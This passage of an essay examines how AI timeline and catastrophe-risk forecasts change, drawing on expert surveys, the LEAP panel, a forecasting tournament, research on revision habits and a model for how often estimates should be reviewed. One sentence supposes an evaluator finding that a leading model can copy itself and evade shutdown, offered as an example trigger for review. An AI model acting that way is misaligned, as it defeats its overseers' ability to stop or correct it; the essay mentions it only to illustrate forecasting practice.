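| Machines better and cheaper in every occupation | 2136 | 2164 | 2116 |

An occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks, so the forecast dates for "tasks" and "occupations" should be close. They were 104 years apart in 2022 and 69 years apart in 2023. Someone who compared the "tasks" answer from 2022 with the "occupations" answer from 2023 would conclude that researchers had pushed their forecast for human-level AI back by 56 years, when the answers to both questions had moved earlier.

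The question format also affects the estimate. In 2023, respondents asked to name the year for a given probability put a 50% chance of human-level performance 17 years away, while those asked to name the probability for a given year put it 34 years away. Grace and colleagues randomly split respondents between the two formats in every round, so the effect should mostly cancel out in comparisons between rounds.

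AI Impacts expanded its survey from two publication venues to six, but this probably doesn't explain the thirteen-year change, because the 58% of respondents in 2023 who had published at the original two conferences gave very similar answers to the whole group. Response rates were low in both years, at 17% and 15%, though this matters less for a comparison than for a single figure. If the same sort of people decline every time, each estimate may be wrong but the change between them will be about right. The comparison is less reliable if different sorts of people reply in each round. ChatGPT's release and two widely publicized open letters on AI risk came between the rounds, and could have made some researchers keener to take part.

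According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey, the invitation didn't mention risk, and respondents who had hardly thought about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median chance of extinction or similar disempowerment, 5%, as everyone else. This makes it unlikely that worried researchers produced the headline figure by responding at a higher rate than others.

After allowing for differences in question wording and sample membership, a reader can be fairly confident that researchers' opinions changed between 2022 and 2023. It is harder to tell whether evidence changed them. ChatGPT was evidence of what AI could do, but it also started a change in the public mood, and a survey of a fresh sample can't show which of the two influenced any particular researcher.

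Estimates of harm did not change in step with the timeline forecasts. The median respondent in 2016, 2022 and 2023 gave a 5% chance of an extremely bad long-run outcome, assuming that human-level AI would exist. From 2022 to 2023, the mean fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of respondents giving at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. Some of that fall may come from a difference in who stayed to answer, because 27% of respondents quit before the end in 2022 and only 5% did in 2023.

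AI Impacts ran another round of its survey in 2024, with almost identical questions. In October 2025 it still described the results as coming soon, and none seem to have appeared since. The 2023 figures are now more than three years old and don't reflect nearly all of the later developments that changed forecasters' minds.

### Going back to the same people

A 2019 survey shows how different the two designs' results can be for the same period. In *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues surveyed a fresh sample of researchers from the two original conferences and also tried to reach all 352 people who had answered AI Impacts' 2016 survey. Of those, 84 replied and 49 gave answers that could be matched with their old ones.

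The date for a 50% chance of human-level AI barely changed between the fresh samples of 2016 and 2019, moving from 2058 to 2060. Among the 49 researchers who were surveyed both times, it moved from 2062 to 2076. Elapsed time alone could account for perhaps three of those fourteen years.

Neither result is conclusive. The fourteen-year shift comes from only 49 people and could be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues asked the fresh sample about an easier milestone, machines that beat the typical paid worker at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks. The returning group got the 2016 wording, which required machines to be better and cheaper at every task. An easier milestone should come sooner, so the change in wording may have hidden a real move towards later dates.

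A panel surveys the same people again, so a change in its estimate can't come from a change in membership, but the people who reply again may not be representative of those who don't. Researchers with undergraduate degrees from Asia, who tend to expect human-level AI sooner, made up 14% of those who replied in 2019 and 29% of those who did not. Having too few of them makes the panel's forecast dates too late in both surveys, but it distorts the change between surveys only if they also revised their forecasts differently from the others.

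In LEAP, a much larger attempt at the same thing, Murphy and colleagues set out to track what experts, superforecasters and the public believe about AI, and why. When the panel started in June 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute listed 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists, 119 specialists in AI policy, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. Panelists answer a new set of questions every month and explain their forecasts. They wrote 1.7 million words of explanation in the first three waves. The institute plans to continue the panel for three years.

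For most of its first year, LEAP asked only new questions, so it couldn't show whether panelists had changed their minds. It first repeated a question in Wave 8, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The question, originally asked in Wave 1 in the summer of 2025, was how much impact AI will have had on society by 2040. Panelists spread their probability across the levels of a ten-level scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 includes agriculture. The scale measures the size of the impact, whether good or bad, so the answers are not timeline forecasts or risk estimates.

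According to the Forecasting Research Institute, 264 experts and superforecasters answered both times. The average expert's expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the average superforecaster's from 7.50 to 7.89. The public's rose by only 0.07. Over nine months, the most common view among superforecasters changed from AI being a technology of the decade to AI being a technology of the century.

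Many individual answers moved up or down in ways the averages don't show. Of the 264 respondents, 74% stayed within one level of their first answer, 15% (about 40 people) went up by more than one level, and 11% (about 29) went down by more than one. If people were equally likely to make a large change in either direction, a split at least that uneven would occur nearly a quarter of the time, so the large changes are weak evidence of a general trend. Many of them may be noise from people who read a vague question slightly differently the second time. The case for a real rise depends mainly on the smaller shifts.

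If the rise is real, evidence is a plausible cause. Superforecasters started lower and moved further, as we would expect if AI progress had surprised them more. The public saw much the same headlines and its estimate did not change, which counts a little against a general change of mood. But the gap between superforecasters and experts also shrank, from 0.36 levels to 0.17. This could reflect the experts' influence, because LEAP publishes its results, and by April 2026 any superforecaster could have looked up what the experts had said the previous summer.

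### Catastrophe estimates four years apart

LEAP's Wave 9, run in May and June 2026, covered catastrophic risk. Its results look comparable to those of the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament because both covered almost the same event, in which AI causes the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The table combines the tournament medians that Hadshar gives with the expert medians from Wave 9, which the Forecasting Research Institute reports separately for slow and rapid AI progress. The superforecasters' medians for 2026 are as quoted by Robins.

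| Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Superforecasters, 2026 | 0.1% | 0.88% | 2.4% |
| AI experts, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Experts, 2026, if progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, 2026, if progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The experts' figures don't reliably show that worry has fallen, even though the 2022 figure of 12% by 2100 is higher than the 2026 median even for rapid progress. The 2022 figure assumes no particular rate of progress and comes from 30 AI specialists in a tournament about existential risk. The 2026 figures each assume a particular rate and come from a panel more than ten times as large that includes economists and policy analysts. Combining them into one overall figure requires a probability for each scenario, and LEAP's own estimates of those probabilities are questionable. *Explaining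 a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* points out that the question behind them did not ask directly how likely each scenario was.

Conditions like these can change an estimate more than years of news can. After the tournament, the organizers asked participants for the chance of human extinction by 2100, assuming that AGI arrives by 2070. The median superforecaster gave 1%. Without that assumption, the same superforecasters had given extinction caused by AI a 0.225% chance.

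That 0.225% also illustrates a membership effect. The median for all the superforecasters in the tournament was 0.38%, and it fell by about two-fifths when the organizers counted only those who answered the later survey. For AI experts, the same change lowered the median from 3% to 2%. Nobody had changed their mind, but a reader who found the two sets of figures under different dates might have concluded that both groups had become much less worried.

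The superforecasters' figures are easier to compare, though Robins doesn't say whether the 2026 medians assume any scenario. Their estimate for 2100 rose only slightly, but the period it covered had shrunk by about four years, so the implied annual risk rose by nearly a fifth. Their estimate for 2030 rose tenfold while the time left fell from about eight years to four and a half, so the implied annual risk rose roughly eighteenfold.

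Some of that change must be a response to the progress of those four years. It is hard to say how much, because probabilities as small as 0.01% are so sensitive to how people enter them. The procedures also differed, since tournament participants worked in teams for months, wrote detailed arguments and competed for prizes, whereas LEAP is a monthly survey. To measure the change properly, the institute would have to ask the people who took part in both the 2022 question again, word for word.

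### Checking for drift

A survey team can detect drift better by planning checks in advance, such as a placebo question about something the news should not affect. Suppose a panel's odds on an AI catastrophe triple after a run of alarming AI incidents. If its odds on a deadly asteroid strike or volcanic eruption double over the same months, much of the rise probably reflects a gloomier mood or a change in how people use the scale. Dividing one factor by the other leaves a 1.5-fold increase to explain, provided that the shift affects both questions equally.

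It is hard to find good placebo questions, meaning ones whose forecasts shouldn't change in response to AI news. Nuclear war and pandemics may not work, because some LEAP panelists wrote that AI is becoming so entangled with every route to catastrophe that they could hardly imagine one without it. If those panelists raised their estimates of nuclear risk after AI news, that would be consistent with their views and not a sign of drift. Natural disasters other than disease are safer choices, and there is already a baseline for them, since the median superforecaster in 2022 gave a 0.05% chance of one killing a tenth of humanity by 2100. Even if placebo forecasts stay the same, that rules out only a general rise in pessimism, not a fashion for worrying about AI in particular.

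One way to tell is to check whether estimates moved most on the questions where the news was most relevant. Between 2016 and 2019, when AI systems got much better at handling language, the year by which researchers saw a 50% chance of AI writing a bestselling novel moved from 2059 to 2034, while the date for human-level AI stayed about the same. General enthusiasm would probably have moved both dates, so this pattern looks more like a response to evidence.

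The timing of a survey can also help distinguish evidence from drift. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes a survey of 421 people that ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. OpenAI announced its model o3 partway through, so some people answered before the news and others answered identically worded questions after it. Opinion has little time to drift in seven weeks. But people chose when to respond, and those who responded after the announcement may already have been more excited about AI. Randomly assigning people to an early or a late date would remove that problem, but the news might not fall between the two dates.

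Written reasons let a reader check whether a forecaster is reacting to anything new. If someone raises an estimate in May and every fact they cite was already in their explanation from the previous summer, those facts don't explain the rise. But people are good at finding reasons after they change an estimate. Robins explained his lower figure for moral goodness partly by events in 2026, and only the recording of the earlier debate shows how far he had been prepared to go before those events. A reason that a forecaster records before the event, in the form "if this happens, I will go to 15%", is much better evidence than one they give with the new number.

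Imitation is harder to detect because panelists read the same newsletters and one another's forecasts. A forecaster who moves towards the group may be learning from it or just following it. The usual precaution is to collect everyone's answers privately, let them talk, and then ask again. The first answers show what people thought on their own. Comparing them with the second shows how the discussion changed people's answers, but not whether a good argument or a confident speaker persuaded them.

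Copying also makes a group look better informed than it is. If the errors of n forecasters have an average correlation of r with one another, their average is only as reliable as that of this many independent forecasters:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

With a correlation of 0.2 between forecasters, all 60 of LEAP's superforecasters raising their estimates together is about as strong evidence as five independent forecasters doing so.

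For questions about the years after 2030, the organizers of the 2022 tournament used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other participants will say and may have encouraged imitation. The people who were best at this gave lower risks. Among the AI experts, the top fifth (only five people) had a median of 3% for an AI catastrophe by 2100, compared with 12% for all the AI experts. Their lower figure deserves extra weight if people who are better at predicting others' answers are also better at predicting the future. But superforecasters scored higher than experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, and Hadshar suggests this is because they are a fairly small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another.

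Agreement can grow without imitation or new evidence, through regression to the mean. When an organizer picks people because their answers are extreme, some of those answers will have been extreme partly by chance, and the people who gave them will tend to be more moderate the next time. This may have happened with the sceptics and concerned forecasters who spent eight weeks debating AI risk in 2023. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the institute recruited them because they disagreed strongly. The gap between their medians narrowed slightly, which regression could have caused even if they had never spoken. A comparison group, chosen the same way but given no debate during the eight weeks, would have shown how much of the change came from the debate.

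A panel can run a similar comparison by regularly adding new members and comparing their answers with those of returning members. If the returning members have changed their answers and the newcomers' answers match the panel's original ones, being on the panel probably caused the change, because returning members have had months to practice and read each other's results. If the returning members haven't changed their answers but the newcomers differ, the panel has probably changed how it recruits. If both groups now differ from the original answers by the same amount, whatever caused the change also affected people outside the panel. That could be evidence or a change of mood, and the comparison can't show which, because newcomers have been exposed to the same news as everyone else.

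## Do people who revise often forecast better, and how much revision is too much?

Someone who revises an AI risk estimate every month may be following the evidence closely or reacting to noise. Nobody can tell which by scoring the estimates, because no question about AI catastrophe has resolved. The best evidence on how revision relates to accuracy comes from a tournament on world politics, where hundreds of questions resolved within months.

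### Frequency, size and confirmation

*Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020) analysed forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, the team that won a tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency between 2011 and 2015. Its main sample was 515 people who had each revised their forecasts on at least ten questions and who worked without seeing anyone else's forecasts. They covered 481 questions, open for a median of 81 days.

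The study measured three habits separately. Frequency is the number of different forecasts a person makes on a question, including the first. Size is the average change per revision in percentage points, regardless of direction. Confirmation is the share of all entries that repeat the previous number. Someone who enters 25%, enters 25% again, then moves to 45% and finally to 9% has made three forecasts with an average revision of 28 points, and one of the four entries is a confirmation.

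The average person made two forecasts per question, so revising usually meant changing the number once. The average revision was 20 points, and 19% of entries were confirmations.

Atanasov and colleagues randomly split each person's questions into two halves, measured habits on one half and accuracy on the other, and repeated this fifty times. They also sorted people into four groups, dividing them at the median frequency (1.6 forecasts per question) and the median revision size (19 points). The table gives each group's Brier score on the 0-to-2 version of the scale.

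| | Infrequent revisions | Frequent revisions |
|---|---|---|
| Small revisions | 0.394 | 0.292 |
| Large revisions | 0.432 | 0.374 |

People who made small, frequent revisions had about a third less error than people who made large, infrequent ones. Each habit also predicted accuracy when the others were held constant. The predicted score improved from 0.39 to 0.33 when the average revision fell from 31 points to 10, and it improved by the same amount when forecasts per question rose from 1.1 to 2.8.

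Confirmation mattered much less. People who confirmed 37% of the time had a predicted score of 0.37, against 0.35 for people who almost never did. Frequent revisers also confirmed often, and before adjusting for the other habits, confirmation had almost no correlation with accuracy. Such a small difference is a poor reason to distrust someone who reviews an estimate and leaves it unchanged.

People who made small revisions had better first forecasts, but their advantage had shrunk by the last one. They also did better on tests of reasoning. People who revised often started out no better than anyone else but had much better last forecasts. They knew more about politics, were more open-minded and clicked on more news links.

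Karvetski (2022), in *Forecasters Who Think Again Are More Accurate*, a white paper from the forecasting company Good Judgment Inc, compared revised forecasts with first forecasts made on the same question on the same day, when everyone had access to the same news. The data came from 2,274 people forecasting 25 questions on the company's public site. The revised forecasts scored 23% better, at 0.278 against 0.362 (lower is better), so recency alone doesn't explain why frequent revisers do better.

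The people who came back to revise may simply have been better forecasters, so Karvetski also compared each person's revised forecast with their original, in 1,921 cases where the revision came within 30 days. Revisions made on the same day as the original improved forecasts the most, when there had been little time for news. He found from the comments that some people had misread the question or entered the wrong number, some had done more research, and some had changed their minds after reading other people's forecasts. Part of the benefit of revising therefore comes from checking one's own work and part from adopting other people's views.

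### Why "make smaller revisions" is bad advice

Atanasov and colleagues tested something similar to halving every revision, which a forecaster might consider after seeing the four-group table. They recalculated everyone's forecasts as if each revision had been up to 30% smaller or larger, then scored the last forecast on each question. Shrinking the revisions made scores up to 4% worse, while enlarging them by 20–30% made scores 0.3% better. About 65% of people would have done better with larger revisions and 25% with smaller ones.

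Small revisions were mostly a sign of a good starting point. If the evidence supports 35%, a forecaster who starts at 30% needs to move only five points, while one who starts at 70% needs to move 35. If the second forecaster copies the first and moves only five points, the forecast will still be 30 points too high.

Training indirectly made people's revisions smaller. The project randomly gave about half its forecasters an hour of instruction. In Scientific American's *How the Best Forecasters Predict Events Such as Election Outcomes*, Atanasov explains that it taught them to start from how often similar events had happened and to average conflicting sources instead of picking a favourite. Although the training didn't include advice to make small revisions, trained forecasters' revisions were 12% smaller, and their accuracy was 8–10% better. They also revised 15% more often, though that difference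 could be due to chance.

Atanasov and colleagues estimate that smaller revisions account for 29% of the training's effect on accuracy. This estimate is less certain than the effect itself, because the project randomly assigned training but not the size of revisions. Learning to start from past frequencies could have improved people's first forecasts, which would have led to both smaller revisions and better scores.

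Each additional revision probably improves accuracy less than the one before. Superforecasters averaged 5.1 forecasts per question and changed them by 11 points at a time. Among 175 superforecasters, those who made smaller revisions were still more accurate, but the link between revision frequency and accuracy was about a third weaker than in the main sample and could have been due to chance. Karvetski also found that the first revision was associated with the largest improvement, and later ones with progressively smaller improvements.

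### A test for too much movement

These comparisons all need outcomes. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, by the economists Augenblick and Rabin (2019), presents a test that works before anyone knows what happened. People who keep changing their forecasts should, on average, become more certain, because they should be learning something. If they revise a lot without becoming more certain, something is wrong with how they are revising.

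Movement is the sum of the squared changes in a credence. Going from 20% to 50% and then to 40% gives a movement of 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.10. Uncertainty is p × (1 − p), where p is the current credence. It is highest at 50%, where it equals 0.25, and falls to zero at 0% and 100%.

For anyone who follows Bayes' rule, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty. Let p be today's credence and q the next one, which is not yet known. By the martingale property, the average of q is p. Writing E for an average over everything that might happen:

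expected movement = E[(q − p)²] = E[q²] − 2p × E[q] + p² = E[q²] − p²

expected fall in uncertainty = p(1 − p) − E[q(1 − q)] = p − p² − E[q] + E[q²] = E[q²] − p²

Expected movement equals the expected reduction in uncertainty at every step, so the two are also equal over any number of steps. If the question eventually resolves, uncertainty ends at zero, so the total expected movement equals the uncertainty at the start.

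Augenblick and Rabin illustrate this with someone who watches two fair coin tosses and forecasts the chance that both land heads. Her forecast starts at 1/4, so her starting uncertainty is 1/4 × 3/4 = 3/16.

| Tosses | Credence | Movement |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 25% → 50% → 100% | 5/16 |
| Heads, tails | 25% → 50% → 0% | 5/16 |
| Tails, heads | 25% → 0% → 0% | 1/16 |
| Tails, tails | 25% → 0% → 0% | 1/16 |

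Each row is equally likely, and the average movement is 3/16. No row has a movement of 3/16, so the rule can be checked only on average.

The average movement is the same however the news arrives. If she sees both coins at once, her forecast rises to 100% a quarter of the time, a movement of 9/16, and falls to 0% the rest of the time, a movement of 1/16. The average is again 3/16. Someone who looks at the evidence only occasionally, or who misses a piece of news, can therefore pass the test as easily as someone who follows it daily. This means the test can't identify a forecaster who isn't paying attention.

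Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to 3,408 forecasters from the Good Judgment Project, who made 593,218 forecasts about 291 events. Counting the outcome as the last step, their forecasts moved 20% more than their uncertainty fell. Random errors in entering numbers could explain this only if they were implausibly large, with a standard deviation of 13 percentage points for someone whose real credence was 50%. Excess movement also persisted among the more active forecasters, with each person's excess in the first half of the year correlating at 0.71 with their excess in the second.

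### Too much movement, too little reaction

The 20% excess seems to contradict the simulation in which most people would have done better with larger revisions, but Atanasov and colleagues found both patterns in their own sample. Only the people in that sample who made small revisions had about the right amount of movement.

The two results are compatible because the simulation scores only the last forecast before the outcome is known, while movement includes every revision. Suppose a forecaster goes from 40% to 70%, back to 40%, then to 60%, and the event happens. Including the final jump to 100%, the movement is 0.38, well above the starting uncertainty of 0.24. Yet if each revision had been 30% larger, the last forecast before the event would have been 66%, closer to the truth.

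Overconfident first forecasts would also produce both results. Someone who starts at 10% on events that happen 30% of the time, and never revises before learning the outcome, has an average movement of 0.3 × 0.9² + 0.7 × 0.1² = 0.25. That is nearly three times the starting uncertainty of 0.09, although this person hasn't overreacted to anything. If they had revised part of the way towards 30%, a larger revision would have been better. This fits the tournament, where people who made large revisions had both the worst first forecasts and the most excess movement. The 20% excess movement therefore can't be read as a 20% overreaction to news.

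A third explanation is that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler tested this in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2024) with two decks of cards, one containing more spades and the other more diamonds. A computer picked a deck at random and showed participants one card from it. Participants then gave the probability that the card came from each deck. The experimenters could make the card almost worthless or nearly decisive as evidence by changing the mix of suits in the decks.

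The 500 participants almost always revised their estimates in the right direction. But they treated very weak evidence as more than twice as strong as it was, and very strong evidence as about two-thirds as strong as it was, with strength measured by the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. They switched from overreacting to underreacting when the card had a 64% chance of coming from the deck it pointed to, a likelihood ratio of about 1.8. Augenblick and colleagues propose that people can tell which way evidence points but are unsure how strong it is, so they treat all evidence as closer to medium strength than it is.

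Their fitted curve gives a sense of what this could mean for AI news:

perceived strength = 0.88 × (true strength)^0.76

People would treat evidence with a likelihood ratio of 6, the figure used earlier for the first Millennium proof, as if the ratio were about 3.9. Someone with even odds on fast and slow progress would move to 80% instead of 86%. They would treat a minor headline with a ratio of 1.1 as if the ratio were 1.16. That error is tiny, but ten such headlines pointing the same way would multiply the odds by 4.4 instead of 2.6, raising a credence of 10% to 33% instead of 22%. The true error might be smaller, since participants who saw several cards reacted less than they did to one card of the same total strength.

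The same pattern appears outside card games. Basketball fans overreacted to baskets in the first quarter of an imagined game, when a basket is weak evidence of who will win, and underreacted in the fourth. Prices in sports betting markets moved too much early in games and generally too little near the end. Prices of bets on the future level of the US stock market showed a similar pattern, moving too much until about two weeks before settlement.

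This could explain the tournament results if most political news is weak, since forecasters would move their forecasts back and forth over minor stories and then revise too little when something important happened. Nobody has measured the strength of the news those forecasters saw, so overconfident first forecasts are at least as good an explanation.

The lesson for AI risk is also uncertain. Most daily news is weak evidence about whether AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100, so overreaction seems likely. But the theory assumes that people know whether the evidence should raise or lower their estimate. When Robins revised his estimate, he took a series of alarming incidents as a reason for some hope, because they had got officials' attention. Augenblick and colleagues expect people to react too little when even the direction of the evidence is unclear.

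Writing down a likelihood ratio before changing the estimate should help with both errors. A forecaster choosing between ratios of 1.1 and 1.16 will see that the headline should hardly change the estimate.

### Testing a record of AI risk estimates

Suppose a forecaster's published estimates of an AI catastrophe by 2100 have been 10%, 20%, 10% and 15%. A critic might call this flip-flopping. The movement is:

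0.10² + 0.10² + 0.05² = 0.0225

This is far too little movement to show that the forecaster revises too much. A Bayesian who starts at 10% should expect a total movement of 0.09 by the time the question resolves, and this forecaster's total is only a quarter of that. Augenblick and Rabin calculate that such a Bayesian has less than a 5% chance of ever exceeding a movement of 1.64. Each move between 10% and 20% adds 0.01, so it would take more than 164 of them to exceed that level. The true 5% threshold is probably lower, because the calculation assumes the worst case, but no realistic record of one person's AI estimates would come near it.

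The test is especially weak for small probabilities, because it squares changes in percentage points. Two full cycles of Carlsmith's mood swings between about 1% and 10% produce a movement of only 0.03, which would pass easily. Yet the bound on how far a credence can grow puts the chance of such swings at 1 in 121 at most, so it is the better check for estimates near zero. Augenblick and Rabin also describe a version of their test that uses Shannon entropy, a measure of uncertainty, to give more weight to changes near 0% and 100%.

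Low movement in a forecaster's record doesn't prove that she revised too little. A forecaster who is sure that the hazard of an AI catastrophe is 0.5% a year would put the risk by 2100 at 31%. If no catastrophe happens, her estimate will correctly fall to zero over 74 years, in steps of less than half a percentage point. Her total movement will be about 0.001, although her expected movement at the start was 0.21. Nearly all of the expected movement came from the possibility of a catastrophe, which would have sent her estimate to 100% in one jump.

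The usual way to strengthen a weak test is to pool many people's records. As a rule of thumb, Augenblick and Rabin recommend a total movement of at least 3, which would take 134 records like the one above. LEAP has enough panelists for that. But the rule is meant for largely independent records, and panelists who answer the same question about AI catastrophe are all reacting to the same news. Their estimates of AI catastrophe by 2100 also cover only one event, compared with 291 in the tournament data.

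The direction of the news also affects the test. Below 50%, any rise in an estimate increases uncertainty, so it counts as movement with nothing learned. In the record above, uncertainty rose from 0.09 to 0.1275 while the forecaster moved by 0.0225, an excess of 0.06. If a panel's estimates mostly start below 50% and then rise, the test will show excess movement whether the panelists have had several years of bad news or have followed a fashion. Researchers could distinguish the two only by averaging over many separate questions, some with good news and some with bad.

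### Why a chart of AGI dates can't fail the test

The movement test can't be applied using only a chart of how forecast dates for AGI have shifted, though people often use such charts to mock forecasters. A 50-point change in a probability is always large because probabilities run from 0% to 100%, but dates have no such scale, so a ten-year shift may be huge for one forecaster and trivial for another.

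Augenblick and Rabin prove that any series of expected values, however erratic, could be the likely result of perfectly rational updating, because a remote possibility can have a large effect on an average. Suppose a forecaster gives a 2% chance that AGI is a thousand years away. That possibility adds 20 years to her expected wait. Lowering that chance to 1% is a small change of mind, but it moves her expected date about ten years earlier.

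To test a series of dates, a reader also needs the variance of each forecast, which is the average squared distance between the possible dates and the expected one. Variance replaces p × (1 − p), and expected movement equals the expected fall in variance. If a forecaster's expected date goes from 2045 to 2035 and then to 2040, the movement is 10² + 5² = 125. If her standard deviation, the square root of the variance, fell from 15 years to 10 over the same period, her variance fell from 225 to 100, a drop of 125 that matches the movement.

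If she had instead claimed a standard deviation of five years at the start, her variance would have been 25, and she would already have moved five times as much as she should have expected to move in total. Even if that range was right, the chance of so much movement could be as high as one in five, so the movement would be a reason to suspect that the range was too narrow, but not proof.

Over five years, the expected date for AGI on Metaculus moved about forty years earlier. If it moved eight years each year, the squared movements add up to 5 × 8² = 320, which a forecaster should expect if they started with a standard deviation of about 18 years. That isn't much uncertainty for an event then thought to be fifty years away. The comparison is rough because Metaculus usually reports medians, which don't obey the rule, and its users change. But the size of the shift alone doesn't show that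 anyone was irrational.

### From three months to several decades

The tournament results may not apply to AI risk, mainly because the tournament's forecasters got feedback. Their questions resolved and they could see their scores, so they could learn how far to trust their first estimates. A person who has forecast AI catastrophe for ten years has had no such feedback. If that person makes only small revisions, the first estimate may have been good, as it tended to be in the tournament, or the person may be stubborn or have stopped paying attention.

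The size of a revision in percentage points is also a misleading measure when people disagree as much as they do about AI, because the same change in odds is far fewer points at 0.1% than at 25%. Ranking forecasters by this measure would make the sceptics look more skilful simply because their estimates are lower. Comparing changes in odds would be fairer, but nobody has shown that small changes in odds predict accuracy on questions like these.

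Forecasters who revised often probably did better partly because they lowered their estimates as deadlines approached. This helped in 73% of the tournament questions that Atanasov and colleagues could classify, where the timing of an event mattered and the event didn't happen. Forecasters would gain almost nothing this way on a question about 2100. If an event has a 0.5% chance of happening each year, 81 days without it should lower the estimate by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

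The results also do not translate into a schedule. Two forecasts over a typical tournament question would mean one revision every month or two if calendar time matters, or one in several decades if the share of the question's lifetime matters. The study gives no reason to choose either, so the interval between reviews has to be based on something else.

Large revisions may also be justified more often in AI forecasting. Atanasov and colleagues warn that their results may not hold in fields where big shifts are common, such as drug trials, where most of the information comes from a few announcements. When they separated out the questions in which something changed or timing didn't matter, the link between small revisions and accuracy was much weaker and could have been chance. AI forecasters had to take into account proofs of two Millennium problems within three months in 2026. Someone who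 had thought such proofs were decades away would have been wrong to move a timeline forecast by only a few months just because superforecasters tend to make small revisions.

The benefit of a second look is the most likely to carry over to AI risk, because it doesn't depend on news or a nearby deadline. People misread long-range questions too, and they can catch the mistake the same afternoon. The training is harder to transfer. Forecasters can still average conflicting sources, but there are no past AI catastrophes from which to calculate a base rate, and much of the disagreement between the sceptical and the worried is about what to use instead.

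## How often should an estimate be reviewed?

A forecaster can review an estimate on fixed dates, after events she named in advance, or continuously as news comes in. Many people who quote a P(doom) do none of these, which is why a podcast in 2025 used Ord's figures from 2019 in its introduction.

Reviewing an estimate on fixed dates, such as the first day of each quarter, keeps it from being neglected when there is no dramatic news. The forecaster corrects for elapsed time and may notice slow changes that never made headlines. Many of these reviews will give her no reason to change the estimate. That is harmless if she is willing to record it as unchanged, but after setting aside an afternoon she may feel she ought to produce a new number.

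Event triggers protect against delay. A forecaster might decide to review her estimate within a week if an independent evaluator finds that a leading model can copy itself and evade shutdown. The danger is that she will pick events that suit her existing view. Take the forecaster in the safety-test example, who gives catastrophe 10%, and suppose she reviews her estimate only if the model fails. A failure has a 24% chance and would take her to 25%. A pass should take her down to about 5.3%, but a pass isn't on her list, so she stays at 10%. Her average later estimate is then:

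0.24 × 25% + 0.76 × 10% = 13.6%

Her choice of triggers has raised her expected estimate by 3.6 points. If a sceptic's only triggers were reassuring events, his estimate would drift down in the same way. One fix is to give every trigger a deadline, so that she also has to review her estimate if the event hasn't happened by then.

Continuous revision keeps an estimate current, and in the tournament on world politics, people who revised often were more accurate. But most days bring only weak evidence about AI catastrophe, and people tend to overrate weak evidence. Letting news accumulate and judging it together may reduce this error. If the curve from the card experiments applies, a reader who judged the ten minor headlines in the earlier example together would multiply her odds by about 2.3 instead of 4.4, which is much closer to the correct 2.6.

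### Staleness against effort

A simple model shows what the best interval depends on. It is an illustration, and nobody has measured its inputs for AI risk.

Think of the estimate that a forecaster would give if she did a full review today. This ideal estimate wanders as news arrives, and its variance grows by s² a month. Her recorded estimate stays where she left it, so t months after a review the expected squared gap between the two is s²t. If she reviews every T months, the squared gap averages s²T/2. Each review also costs her some effort, c, which the model expresses in the same units of squared error. Spread over T months, the effort comes to c/T a month, so:

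average cost = s²T/2 + c/T

The first term rises with T and the second falls. The total is lowest where they are equal, at T = √(2c/s²).

If s is 2 percentage points and c is 18, the best interval is √(36/4), or three months. A c of 18 means that she dislikes doing one review about as much as leaving her estimate 4.2 points off for a month, since 4.2² is about 18.

| Months between reviews | Cost of staleness | Cost of effort | Total |
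|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 18 | 20 |
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| 6 | 12 | 3 | 15 |
| 12 | 24 | 1.5 | 25.5 |

The exact interval doesn't matter much. Reviewing every six weeks or every six months costs only 25% more than reviewing every three months, but reviewing yearly costs more than twice as much.

The forecaster can't choose s freely, because her current credence limits how much total movement she should expect. At 10%, she should expect her squared changes to add up to 0.09, or 900 squared percentage points, by the time the question resolves. If s is 2 points, the squared changes average 4 a month and would reach 900 in 225 months, or about 19 years. That value therefore suits someone who expects the question of AI catastrophe to be largely settled by the mid-2040s. If she expects the evidence to arrive evenly until 2100, s is about 1 point and the best review interval is six months.

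By the same calculation, a sceptic whose estimate is 0.1% should review it about once every five years. The interval is this long because the model measures errors in percentage points, so it treats a rise from 0.1% to 1% as trivial. Anyone with a very low estimate should measure errors in odds instead, which would shorten the interval.

### When news comes in jumps

Suppose instead that important news is rare. A forecaster's ideal estimate is near 40%. It stays still for years at a time and then jumps 12 points up or down, on average once every 36 months. Its variance still grows by 12²/36, or 4, a month. If she reviews only on fixed dates, the best interval is still three months and the loss is still 12, but she will find nothing new in about 92% of her reviews.

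If the jumps come from events she can't miss, she does far better by waiting for them. Reviewing straight after each one comes to 18/36, or 0.5 a month, and her estimate is never stale. Even if she takes a month to get to each review, the total is only 4.5.

Her triggers will probably miss some events, though. If they catch three-quarters of the jumps, the rest add 1 squared point a month, and the best interval between scheduled reviews is six months. With half-yearly reviews and the triggers, the combined total for error and review effort is about 6.4, roughly half the total for quarterly reviews alone. A forecaster who trusts her triggers can therefore schedule reviews less often, but she still needs to schedule them because she can't know beforehand what her list leaves out.

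### Kwa's case for constant small changes

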